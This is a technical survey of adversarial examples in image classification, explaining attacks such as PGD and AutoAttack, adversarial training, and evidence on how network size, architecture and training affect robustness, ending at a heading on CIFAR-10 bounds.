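# Model size, architecture and adversarial robustness, and what robustness says about learned features

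## Adversarial examples, robust accuracy and what model size means

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the standard case, an image classifier labels a photograph correctly until an attacker shifts its pixel values by amounts a person would hardly notice. Christian Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to the effect in neural networks in 2013, and most defences proposed since have failed to prevent it. The effect raises the questions of whether larger networks, or networks of a particular design, are reliably harder to fool, and whether a network's resistance to attack reveals which features of the data it has learned. A feature is any pattern in the input that helps to predict the label, whether or not it survives an attack. The answers to both questions depend on what the attacker may do and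 how hard the attacker tries, and the first also depends on what "larger" means.

### What the attacker may do

A threat model specifies the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*). The goal is usually to cause any wrong answer, though a targeted attack aims for a particular one. Most work makes the white-box assumption that the attacker knows the architecture and every weight. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, because a defence that holds against a fully informed attacker also holds against an uninformed one, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

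The attacker's capability is specified by a budget ε, which limits the size of the perturbation δ added to the image x. Size can be measured in several ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can concentrate the changes in a few pixels or spread them over many. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) describes the four tracks of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers. Two use ℓ∞ at 8/255, one on CIFAR-10 and one on CIFAR-100 (32×32 colour images in 10 and 100 classes). Another uses ℓ2 at 0.5 on CIFAR-10, and the fourth uses ℓ∞ at 4/255 on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes, usually at 224×224).

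These budgets allow different changes to an image. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and an ℓ∞ attack that moves each of them by the full 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. An ℓ2 attack of length 0.5 can move one value by half the brightness range. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 CIFAR-10 defences under four norms, and the defence that ranked first under ℓ∞ ranked in the bottom half under the other three. A claim that a model is robust is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the norm and ε.

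The set-up also assumes that a small change doesn't change the true label, which is mostly correct. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran a small human study on CIFAR-10 images that a strong attack had altered within 8/255. They estimated that about a tenth of the images no longer fit their original label, so a score of 100% is probably not a sensible target at that budget.

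### Why tiny changes add up

Take a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and sums the products into a score, w·x. A perturbation changes the score by w·δ. Under an ℓ∞ budget the attacker's best choice is to push every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the score then moves by

ε × Σ|wᵢ|.

With 3,072 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the shift is about 0.96. Each input contributes only roughly 0.0003, but all the contributions have the same sign. If the signs were random, most contributions would cancel and the typical shift would be about 0.017, some 55 times smaller. This is why a classifier can be stable under random noise and still fail under attack.

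The argument comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They tested it on a logistic regression that classified handwritten 3s and 7s with 1.6% error, and the error rose to 99% at ε = 0.25. They then proposed that deep networks fail for the same reason, because they are built from nearly linear parts. For a deep network, the gradient of the loss (the training penalty for a wrong answer) takes the place of the weights. This gives a one-step attack called the fast gradient sign method, which computes x + ε·sign(∇ₓL).

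The attack works on deep networks, but the linear explanation for it is weaker there. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are more non-linear along the attack direction than along random directions, which is the opposite of what the linear explanation requires. The argument that many small input changes can add up to a large effect still holds, but the claim that a deep network is close to linear across the whole perturbation budget does not.

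### Projected gradient descent

Taking more than one step strengthens the attack considerably, so the loss is not linear within the budget. If it were, a single step would be the best possible attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard multi-step attack, works as follows.

1. Start at a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives, for each pixel value, the direction that makes the correct answer less likely.
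3. Move every value by a small step α in that direction.
4. Project back: reset any value that has strayed more than ε from its original to the limit, and keep all values within the valid brightness range.
5. Return to step 2, a fixed number of times.

In symbols, xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))), where y is the correct label and Π is the projection in step 4. Despite the word "descent" in its name, the attack increases the loss. A common setting is ten steps of size 2/255, enough to cross the allowed range from one side to the other.

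In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested a single CIFAR-10 network under attacks of increasing strength. Its accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. An attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists, so robust accuracy measured by running attacks is an upper bound on the true value, and a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is.

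### AutoAttack

PGD can overstate robust accuracy far more for some models than for others, which can change their ranking. It usually works by increasing the cross-entropy loss, which is almost flat where the network is very confident, and in finite-precision arithmetic the gradient can round to exactly zero. Multiplying a network's output scores by a large constant leaves all its answers the same but makes PGD stall. Researchers call this gradient masking.

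Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack to close such gaps. It combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD on cross-entropy that halves its step size when progress stalls;
- the same method on a different loss, the gap between the correct class's score and a rival's, divided by a gap among the top scores so that rescaling cancels out;
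- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients at all.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. One of the defences tested had 79.7% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack alone and 40.2% under all four.

AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than reported for all but one of 49 published networks, and the gap exceeded ten points for 13 of them. It also reversed rankings based on the reported scores. One CIFAR-10 defence fell from 66.9% to 26.9%, while another fell only from 62.5% to 59.5%.

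AutoAttack is a set of attacks, and a stronger one could exist. Scionis and colleagues assembled larger ensembles and ran them on 13 defences. The ensembles lowered robust accuracy by a further 1.5 points on average under ℓ2, but left it 0.2 points higher than AutoAttack did under ℓ∞. Most of the literature uses ℓ∞, and there the AutoAttack figure is about as low as current gradient attacks can get.

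### Training against the attack

Standard training minimises the average loss on unaltered data. Adversarial training minimises the average loss after an attack:

min over θ of E[ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the network's weights and E for the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately; the outer minimum is ordinary training on the images that PGD returns. The attack runs afresh on every batch, because the network it targets keeps changing. This is expensive. Bartoldson and colleagues put a training iteration with a ten-step attack at nine times the cost of a normal one.

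The quality of the attack used in training also matters. Mądry and colleagues found that at large ε, networks trained only against the one-step attack overfit to it and had no resistance to PGD.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from a decomposition. A model fails on an attacked image either because it was already wrong on the clean one, or because it was right but the image lies within ε of the decision boundary. Robust error is the sum of the two. Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term. In the form that Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, use, the loss is

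L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ of KL(f(x), f(x + δ)),

where f(x) is the network's predicted distribution over labels and KL measures how far apart two distributions are. The correct label appears only in the first term. The second penalises any movement of the prediction, right or wrong, so it is purely a stability term, and β sets the exchange rate between the two.

Raising robust accuracy can lower clean accuracy considerably. When Zhang and colleagues increased the weight on stability from 0.1 to 5 for a small residual network on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under PGD rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, but clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. The architecture and parameter count stayed fixed, so if a small network and a large one are trained with different values of this weight, a difference in their accuracy may come from the weight rather than the size. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's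 data has 75.3% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy, while the best undefended model reaches 99.5% on clean images.

### Three measures that people confuse

Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack at a fixed ε. Attack success rate is the share of initially correct images that the attack turns into errors. Because the second measure excludes images the model already misclassified, a model with poor clean accuracy can still look good on it. Definitions also vary, and Carlini and colleagues note that some papers do not require the model to have classified the image correctly before the attack. Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) score robustness as one minus the attack success rate in *Robust ART*, a large comparison of architectures, so their figures are not directly comparable with RobustBench's.

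Two defended ImageNet models from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) show how easily the ranking can reverse. The success rates in the last column follow from the accuracies.

| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | AutoAttack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50-2 | 68.9M | 69.6% | 48.4% | 42.4% | 39.1% |
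| XCiT-S12 (a transformer) | 26.3M | 74.5% | 46.0% | 43.1% | 42.1% |

The larger model does better under PGD, worse under AutoAttack, and better again when the models are compared by success rate. The AutoAttack gap is only seven of the 1,000 test images, which is too small to rely on, but many claims about architecture are based on gaps not much larger.

The remaining measure has no fixed budget. It is the mean or median, across images, of the smallest perturbation that succeeds on each one. A 2018 competition that Zhang and colleagues won used the mean ℓ2 distance. This measure can rank models differently from robust accuracy because two models may lose accuracy at different rates as ε grows. Suppose one model classifies 60% of images correctly at 8/255 and almost none at 10/255, while another classifies 50% correctly at 8/255 and most of those correctly up to 20/255. The first has the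 higher robust accuracy at 8/255, but the second may well have the larger mean distance. Scionis and colleagues found that 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five ranks under ℓ2 as ε varied. Under ℓ∞, they found only one pair of models whose order reversed beyond the standard budget.

### What "larger" can mean

Capacity is the complexity of the functions that a network can represent. Researchers gauge it indirectly by counting parameters, layers, channels or operations. Parameters are the adjustable weights. Depth is the number of layers in sequence, and width is the number of channels (parallel feature maps) in each layer. Operations per input, usually given in billions of floating-point operations (GFLOPs), measure the computation needed to classify one image.

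WideResNets, the most widely used models in this literature, are named for their depth and width. WideResNet-28-10 has 28 layers and is ten times as wide as the base design. Debenedetti and colleagues report that it has 36 million parameters and needs 10.5 GFLOPs per image, while WideResNet-70-16 has 266 million and needs 77.6. Increasing width adds more parameters than increasing depth by a similar factor. Among the models Bartoldson and colleagues trained, going from 28 to 82 layers at width 4 raises the parameter count from 6 million to 20 million, while tripling the width at 28 layers raises it from 6 million to 53 million, because each layer connects every incoming channel to every outgoing one.

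Parameters and operations grow together within that family, but input resolution affects them differently. A convolution applies the same small set of weights across the whole image, so doubling the image's height and width quadruples the operations without adding weights to the layer. Higher resolution also gives the attacker more values to change. A 224×224 image has 150,528 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR image, and in the linear example the worst-case shift grows by the same factor unless the weights shrink.

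### Residual, mobile and transformer designs

A residual block adds a correction F(x) to its input x and outputs x + F(x), where F is typically two or three convolutions. The addition gives the training signal a direct path through the network, which makes very deep networks trainable. ResNet and WideResNet are stacks of these blocks.

Mobile networks save computation by factoring the convolution. An ordinary 3×3 convolution from 128 channels to 128 channels needs 147,456 weights. A depthwise separable convolution needs only 17,536, because it filters each channel separately with a 3×3 filter and then mixes the channels with a 1×1 convolution. MobileNetV2 uses this in an inverted bottleneck block, which expands an input with few channels to several times as many, filters them depthwise, and reduces the result to few channels again. A residual connection adds the block's input to its output.

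A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, commonly 16×16 pixels, and turns each into a vector. Its layers alternate between self-attention, which gives each patch a weighted mix of information from all the others, and a small network that processes each patch separately. Residual connections add the input of each of these steps to its output. Unlike a convolution, attention can connect opposite corners of the image in the first layer.

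Model families scale in different ways. Among the architectures that Tang and colleagues tested, ResNet-18 and ResNet-152 differ mainly in depth, the MobileNetV2 variants from ×0.5 to ×1.4 differ in width, and ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 differ in patch size, which changes the number of operations by about a factor of four but barely changes the number of parameters. Robustness can also differ between models with the same architecture and size. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* lists two defended versions of Swin-B, a transformer with 87.8 million parameters, that score 38.8% and 53.1% under AutoAttack.

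## Networks trained without a defence: size and architecture family compared

Training alone can make two networks of identical design differ in robustness, so the simplest way to test the effects of size and design is to compare networks trained without a defence. Several groups have attacked large sets of image classifiers trained only on unaltered images. Within most families, larger networks are somewhat harder to fool, at least when the attacker may change very little. Across families, parameter count predicts robustness poorly. At a perturbation limit of 2/255, half of what RobustBench allows on ImageNet, the accuracy of undefended networks can fall to nearly zero, so size and design can make little difference.

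### Eighteen published models

Su, Zhang and colleagues made the first broad comparison in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018). They tested 18 published ImageNet models from seven families, ranging from a MobileNet with 0.5 million parameters to VGG-19, a plain stack of convolutions with 144 million. For each correctly classified image in a random set of 1,000, they picked a wrong class at random and searched for the smallest perturbation that produced it. They used an iterated fast gradient sign method under ℓ∞ and the Carlini–Wagner attack under ℓ2. The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises the perturbation's length plus a penalty for missing the target class. Both attacks succeeded almost every time on every model, so the models differed only in how large a change the attacker needed.

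The more accurate models tended to need smaller changes. Six models lay on the frontier, where no other model was both more accurate and harder to fool. For those six the ℓ∞ fit was

smallest change = 0.029 · ln(error) + 0.062,

where error is one minus clean accuracy and brightness runs from 0 to 1. Halving the error therefore lowers the required change by 0.029 × ln 2, about 0.02, or five brightness steps out of 255. The formula gives 9.6 steps for AlexNet, an eight-layer network from 2012 with 56.9% accuracy. For NASNet, which came out of an automated design search and reaches 82.7%, it gives 2.8. Su and colleagues suggest that a model has to react to small differences if it is to tell similar classes apart, such as breeds of dog, and that an attacker can exploit this sensitivity. The fit leaves out 12 of the 18 models, though, so it describes the best compromises available in 2018 and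 not the typical model.

Size explains much less. AlexNet and ResNet-v2-152 both have about 60 million parameters, yet according to the fit, AlexNet tolerates twice as large a change. Models of the same family had similar robustness even where their sizes differed several-fold, and Su and colleagues concluded that architecture matters more than size. They illustrate this by contrasting AlexNet with a MobileNet of 1.4 million parameters that has similar accuracy but was more vulnerable on every measure. This is a poor example because AlexNet is also some 40 times larger, so the comparison is equally consistent with the view that size protects.

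Within a family, deeper networks took slightly larger ℓ∞ changes to fool. This held for ResNets, DenseNets (in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block) and Inception networks (which run filters of several sizes in parallel). The deeper networks were also more accurate, so this effect runs against the overall trend, in which more accurate networks were less robust.

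### Forty-nine architectures with aligned training

The developers of the 18 published models had trained them with different procedures. Tang and colleagues built RobustART to remove that difference. They trained 49 ImageNet architectures from 15 families for 100 epochs (passes through the training data), with the same image augmentation and batch size.

They then ran nine attacks at three strengths. The weakest setting allows 0.5/255 under ℓ∞, 0.5 under ℓ2 and 100 under ℓ1, the sum of the absolute changes to all values. The middle setting allows four times as much and the strongest sixteen times. Their main score, worst-case attack robustness, is the share of initially correctly classified images on which every attack at a given strength fails. Most of the differences between architectures appear at the weakest setting, where the ℓ∞ limit is half a brightness step, a change too small for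 an ordinary 8-bit image file to store.

In most families, including ResNet and RegNetX (a family of convolutional networks with regularly scaled widths and depths), robustness rose with the number of parameters and with the number of operations. Clean accuracy rose too, so the trade-off between accuracy and robustness that Su and colleagues found across families is not a general rule within a single family.

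The exceptions were the mobile networks MobileNetV2, MobileNetV3 and ShuffleNetV2, whose larger versions were not reliably more robust. Tang and colleagues conjecture that adding capacity to lightweight networks does not help, but their optimizer experiment suggests that training is part of the problem. They had trained the convolutional networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). When they switched the largest MobileNetV3 to AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, its robustness under ℓ∞ PGD rose from 11.4% to 21.6% and its clean accuracy from 69.2% to 73.6%. ResNet and RegNetX mostly became less robust after the same switch. The mobile families might scale better under AdamW, but the experiment tested only one size of each family, which isn't enough to tell.

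Architecture made a large difference to robustness between networks of similar size. WideResNet-101-2 and RepVGG-B3 have almost the same parameter count and clean accuracy. (RepVGG trains with parallel branches and merges them into single convolutions afterwards.) WideResNet scored 9.6% on worst-case robustness and RepVGG 4.1%; under ℓ∞ PGD at 0.5/255, they scored 36.6% and 23.7%. That 12.9-point PGD gap is only slightly larger than the 10.2-point difference that the choice of optimizer made for MobileNetV3.

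The most robust networks were vision transformers from the ViT, DeiT and ViTAE families. DeiT uses the same design as ViT with a training recipe for smaller datasets, and ViTAE adds convolutional elements. Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, behaved more like a convolutional network. None of the five most robust architectures was among the five most accurate.

These comparisons apply to very weak attacks. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 had a worst-case robustness of 22.3% at the weakest attack setting, 0.06% at the middle one and zero at the strongest. Mixer-B/16, which uses neither convolution nor attention, went from 19.9% to 0.10% to zero. When Tang and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 on an equal mix of clean and attacked images, its score at the middle setting rose from 0.06% to 22.3%. No two undefended architectures in the benchmark differ by nearly that much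 at the same setting.

### Sampled networks and the effect of input size

Named architectures differ in many ways at once, so Tang and colleagues isolated single factors by training three supernets, which are large networks that contain many smaller ones with shared weights. Two were ResNets and one was a MobileNetV3. They drew 200 networks from each supernet to study size and another 50 from each to study each of four factors, for a total of 1,200.

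As with the named models, larger sampled ResNets were more robust, but larger MobileNetV3s were not. Extra layers in the last stage improved robustness in all three supernets, while extra layers elsewhere, or in the network as a whole, had no clear effect. A larger sum of convolution kernel sizes also improved robustness. Larger input images reduced it in all three supernets.

EfficientNets grow in depth, width and input resolution together. In the benchmark, they became less robust under ℓ∞ PGD from B0 to B4 but more robust under ℓ1 and ℓ2 PGD. Tang and colleagues suspect that resolution explains the difference, and simple arithmetic suggests they are probably right. B0 takes images of 224×224 pixels and B2 takes 260×260, which is 35% more values. An ℓ∞ attacker can still change each value by up to ε, so the maximum Euclidean length of the perturbation grows by 16%. An ℓ2 attacker must spread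 a fixed length over more values, so the typical change per value falls by 14%. Under ℓ1 it falls by 26%. Higher resolution therefore helps the ℓ∞ attacker and hinders the other two. How much of the difference this explains is unclear, because depth and width grew as well.

### A size law from 36 models

A much more favourable result for size comes from Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. They tested 36 ImageNet classifiers with between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters and fitted

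attack success rate (%) = −13.39 · log₁₀(parameters) + 141.18.

A model ten times larger should therefore have an attack success rate 13.39 percentage points lower. The formula gives a rate of 42.0% for a network of 25.6 million parameters, the size of ResNet-50, and 28.6% for one of 256 million. Doubling the size lowers the rate by about four points. The line reaches zero at 35 billion parameters, so it can only describe the range of sizes to which it was fitted.

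Larger models usually train on more data, and in this set the correlation between model size and dataset size was 0.59. Zimmerli and colleagues fitted a second formula with both variables. The coefficient for model size barely moved, to −12.53, while the one for data shrank from −3.16 to −0.46. This separates size from the amount of data but not from design, data quality or training method, and those can matter as much as a tenfold change in size. Some models lie far from the line:

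| Model | Parameters | Success rate from the formula | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEiTv2-B, two fine-tuning schedules | 86M | 34.9% | 25.4% and 20.1% |
| SwinV2-L | 198M | 30.1% | 16.8% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, four training sets | 428M | 25.6% | 18.5% to 27.1% |
| DINOv2-G | 1,140M | 19.9% | 10.3% |

The better BEiTv2-B model scores what the formula gives for a network about 13 times its size.

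The bigger difficulty is what the tests measure. There are six groups:

- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness;
- semi-transparent circles, diamonds, squares or knit patterns laid over the image;
- a second, more configurable set of polygon masks;
- the object cut out and pasted onto a black or patterned background;
- ImageNet-C, which applies noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions at five severities;
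- ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sketches, embroidery and other renditions of the same classes.

Zimmerli and colleagues call these black-box attacks, but none of them searches for a change that would fool a particular model. The colour shifts are random, and the masks are the same for every network. The changes have no perturbation budget, and many are obvious to the eye. The success rate is therefore an ordinary error rate on altered images, averaged over six kinds of alteration.

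A worst-case attacker searches for the most damaging direction, and the linear example showed that a model can be stable under random changes and still be vulnerable to such an attack. RobustART included both kinds of test, and they ranked models differently. ViT-B/16 beat ResNeXt-101, a ResNet variant with grouped convolutions, under AutoAttack but lost to it on ImageNet-C. The size law is therefore good evidence that larger models are more robust to altered images, but weak evidence about adversarial examples in the usual sense. Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to future work.

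Even on these tests, targeted training can substitute for a larger model. On a ten-class task under the most severe polygon mask, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 26.2% of images correctly, while a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on a simpler and fainter mask reached 87.2%. DINOv2-B, which has more than three times as many parameters, reached 86.5% without such training.

Zhang, Ding and Liu (2025) use "robustness" even more broadly in *Beyond ImageNet*, a study of mobile networks. They use it to mean consistent accuracy across seven datasets, with no changes to the images.

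### Looking for a better predictor than parameter count

If parameter count predicts poorly across families, some other measure of complexity might do better. Khachaturov and Mullins (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, propose effective dimensionality. It starts from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Each eigenvalue λᵢ of this matrix gives the curvature of the loss along one direction in weight space. Effective dimensionality is

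N = Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + z),

where z is a positive constant. A direction with curvature far above z counts as nearly one and a flat direction as nearly zero. With z = 1 and eigenvalues of 100, 10, 1 and 0.01, the sum is 0.99 + 0.91 + 0.50 + 0.01, or about 2.4. The measure roughly counts the directions in which the data have pinned the weights down, so a network with millions of parameters can have a low value.

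Khachaturov and Mullins computed effective dimensionality for ResNet, ShuffleNetV2 and YOLOv8 classifiers on ImageNet, and for ResNet, MobileNetV2, ShuffleNetV2, RepVGG and VGG on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They attacked the networks at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and measured robustness as accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy. Larger models within a family tended to be more robust, though the gain was sometimes marginal and some families showed none. Across families, they found little correlation between size and robustness. Networks with lower effective dimensionality were generally more robust, and in most families the larger networks had lower values. This would explain why size helps within a family, since the larger networks are simpler by this measure after training.

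The evidence for that explanation is thin. ResNet on ImageNet and VGG on CIFAR did not fit the pattern between size and dimensionality, and they were also the main outliers in the comparison with robustness. The AutoAttack results use top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five highest-scoring labels. AutoAttack only tries to move the right label out of first place, so an image can still count as correct after a successful attack. Khachaturov and Mullins also acknowledge that the relationship is only a correlation, and the measure can't be used directly to choose which design to train because computing it requires a trained network.

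A second candidate is the range of spatial frequencies a network relies on. Low frequencies carry an image's broad shapes and shading, and high frequencies carry its fine detail. In *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2024) observe that perturbations swamp the high frequencies of natural images much more than the low ones. A network that relies on low frequencies should therefore be harder to disturb.

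In *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, a doctoral thesis that incorporates this work, Luo (2025) splits each image into eight frequency bands and runs the network on all 256 combinations of bands kept and removed. The importance of a band is its Shapley value, the average improvement from adding it to the others. Luo combines the eight values into one score using a weighted sum, in which each higher band has 0.75 times the weight of the band below. Luo reports that parameter count does not correlate with this score across a range of ImageNet models, but in the caption to the same results answers "yes" to the question of whether parameter size plays a role.

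Luo chose the factor 0.75 in the score because it gave the best correlation with measured robustness, so that correlation is partly built in. The adversarial check uses budgets of 0.1 to 0.2, or about 25 to 51 brightness steps, and measures how far the probability of the correct class moves. If the attack drives that probability to zero, the movement equals the clean probability, so a network that gave the correct class a low probability before the attack looks more robust. The thesis also notes that attacks on low frequencies can fool networks. The result adds a little to the evidence against parameter count, but most of that evidence comes from the direct attacks.

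### What confounds these comparisons

The ranking of families can easily change. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) compares four identically trained, undefended networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, attacked at ε = 0.25. The last column is calculated from the two accuracies.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share of correct answers that survive |
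|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 with batch normalisation | 138.4M | 82.5% | 41.4% | 50% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6M | 79.0% | 45.9% | 58% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 68.9M | 80.5% | 51.4% | 64% |
| DenseNet-161 | 25.0M | 83.3% | 57.5% | 69% |

The largest network is the least robust and the smallest is the most robust, although widening the ResNet still helps. DenseNet-161 is both more accurate and more robust than VGG-16, which contradicts the 2018 ranking, where no model more accurate than a VGG network, including DenseNet-161, was harder to fool. The two studies differ in the number of classes, the attack and its goal, the training, and probably the VGG variant, so the figures don't show why the results disagree. Adversarial training at the same budget raised all four networks to between 73.6% and 78.3%. VGG-16 gained 33 points, twice the original gap between the best and worst networks.

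The size of a robustness gap depends on whether the score includes clean accuracy. Tang and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 twice, once with the aligned recipe and once with a recipe tuned for transformers. The aligned version had 66.7% clean accuracy and 22.3% worst-case robustness, against 75.1% and 18.7% for the tuned one. These robustness figures count only images that the network classified correctly before the attack. Over all images, robust accuracy is 14.8% for the aligned version and 14.0% for the tuned one, so the gap shrinks from 3.6 points to less than one. The same correction would hurt the transformers in the main ranking, because a ResNet-50 with the 76.3% clean accuracy it reached in the benchmark needs only 19.5% worst-case robustness to match the aligned ViT-B/16.

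Even aligned training isn't quite equal. Transformers failed to learn under SGD, so Tang and colleagues trained them with AdamW, a smaller learning rate and a much larger weight decay. Bai and colleagues (2021) instead trained ResNet-50 with the recipe of DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size. The difference in adversarial robustness disappeared, according to the summary in *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025). Their work extended to adversarial training, so it does not directly overturn the ranking of undefended networks, but it makes it difficult to defend a general claim that transformers are harder to fool. An architecture's name may not identify one set of weights either. Torchvision, a standard software library, offers ImageNet weights from an original and an improved recipe, and Bunzel had to specify which set *VanillaBench* uses.

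Extra data can improve one kind of robustness while reducing another. Tang and colleagues pre-trained ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-21K, a collection of 14 million images, before the usual training. The transformer's score on ImageNet-C rose from 29.9 to 50.2, but worst-case adversarial robustness fell for both networks. A large model trained on a large dataset could therefore do well in the 36-model study and badly against PGD.

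Su and colleagues compared models with different input sizes, so they divided their ℓ2 distances by the number of pixels. This overcorrects for resolution, because when every value changes by the same amount, the ℓ2 distance grows only with the square root of the number of values. The same change per value therefore scores 1.75 times higher on a 128×128 input than on a 224×224 one. Their ℓ∞ results don't have this problem.

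The perturbation size can also reverse a ranking. Under ℓ∞ PGD, DeiT was more robust than ResNeXt at 0.5/255 but less robust at 2/255. At 8/255, undefended networks may get every answer wrong, so their robustness can't be compared. Whether larger EfficientNets were more or less robust than smaller ones depended on the norm.

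## Why resisting attack might require a larger network

Standard training does not teach a network to keep its answer the same when an image changes slightly, which helps explain why larger undefended networks are barely more robust to a strong attack. Adversarial training gives the network a harder task, and several theoretical results suggest that this task requires more capacity. The best known is a lower bound on how sensitive a network of a given size must be to small changes in its input. The bound depends on assumptions that images only partly satisfy, and other results show that extra parameters can leave a model just as vulnerable or make it more so.

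### Separating regions instead of points

An accurate classifier needs a boundary that separates training points of different classes. A robust one also needs that boundary to stay outside the region an attacker can reach around each point, which is a cube under ℓ∞ and a ball under ℓ2.

In a two-dimensional example, two points of class A lie at (0, 0.5) and (6, 0.5), and one point of class B lies between them at (3, −0.5). The horizontal axis separates the classes. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 1 can move each point anywhere within a square around it. The three squares don't overlap, so a robust classifier exists. But no straight line can separate the A squares from the B square, because the A squares reach down to −0.5 and the B square between them reaches up to 0.5. The boundary has to pass under the first square, over the second and under the third, and a network needs extra units to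 make those bends.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, used two artificial tasks to prove that the gap in complexity can be real. In the first, the label is +1 or −1, and each of n inputs equals the label with probability 0.51 and its opposite with probability 0.49. The sign of the inputs' sum predicts the label very well when n is large. With 100,000 inputs, the sum averages 2,000 in the right direction, with a standard deviation of about 316. Random noise hardly affects it, but an attacker who can change each input by 0.5 can shift the sum by 50,000. Nakkiran shows that every linear classifier keeps a substantial error rate under this attack, however large n is. A classifier that first rounds each input to +1 or −1 undoes the perturbation completely, but a linear classifier can't do this because rounding is non-linear.

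Rounding takes little computation, so the second task uses a harder function to make the gap exponential. The label is g(z), where z is a string of bits and g is so irregular that no algorithm can predict it noticeably better than guessing in less than exponential time. The input contains z and one extra number, ε·g(z), which reveals the label. A classifier that reads this number is perfectly accurate, but an attacker can erase the number, and the classifier then has to compute g. Nakkiran concedes that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature, so the result doesn't show that classifying photographs involves a similar gap.

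In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved that the data alone can force a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Nakkiran objects that people seem to classify images both accurately and robustly, so the trade-off may arise because current classifiers are too simple. If that's right, a large enough network should be able to improve on both measures at once.

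### The law of robustness

The most general argument for size comes from *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021). The paper measures sensitivity by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the ℓ2 length of the change in input that causes it. If a function outputs +1 on an image and has Lipschitz constant L, no perturbation shorter than 1/L can make the output negative. A small constant therefore guarantees robustness, but a function with a large constant may still be robust, because the constant depends on the worst place in the input space, which may be far from any real image.

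The law concerns a model with p parameters and n training examples in d dimensions. It has three main assumptions:

- The labels are noisy, and the model's mean squared error on the training data is below the noise level by some fixed margin. The model must therefore have memorised part of the noise.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. Formally, a function with Lipschitz constant L differs from its mean by t or more with probability at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), for some constant c. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere have this property, and the law also allows mixtures of such distributions.
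- The parameters are bounded in size, and a small change in them changes the output only slightly.

Under these assumptions, with high probability, every model in the class that fits this well has a Lipschitz constant of at least about

√(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the noise and the margin. The usual rule of thumb is that fitting n points takes about n parameters. To fit them with a Lipschitz constant near 1 takes about nd.

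The proof is a counting argument. Suppose the labels are coin flips, and fix one function with Lipschitz constant L before looking at the data. Isoperimetry makes the function nearly constant, so it can't be close to +1 on a large share of inputs and close to −1 on another large share. One of those regions has probability at most about exp(−d/L²). To fit the labels, roughly half the training points must land in that region, so the chance that the function fits the whole training set is at most about exp(−nd/L²), leaving out constants.

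The parameters have infinitely many possible settings, but nearby settings give nearly the same function, so a grid of about exp(p) functions can approximate all of them. The chance that at least one function on the grid fits the data is at most exp(p − nd/L²), which is negligible unless p is at least nd/L². Rearranging this condition gives the law, L ≥ √(nd/p).

### What the bound gives for CIFAR-10

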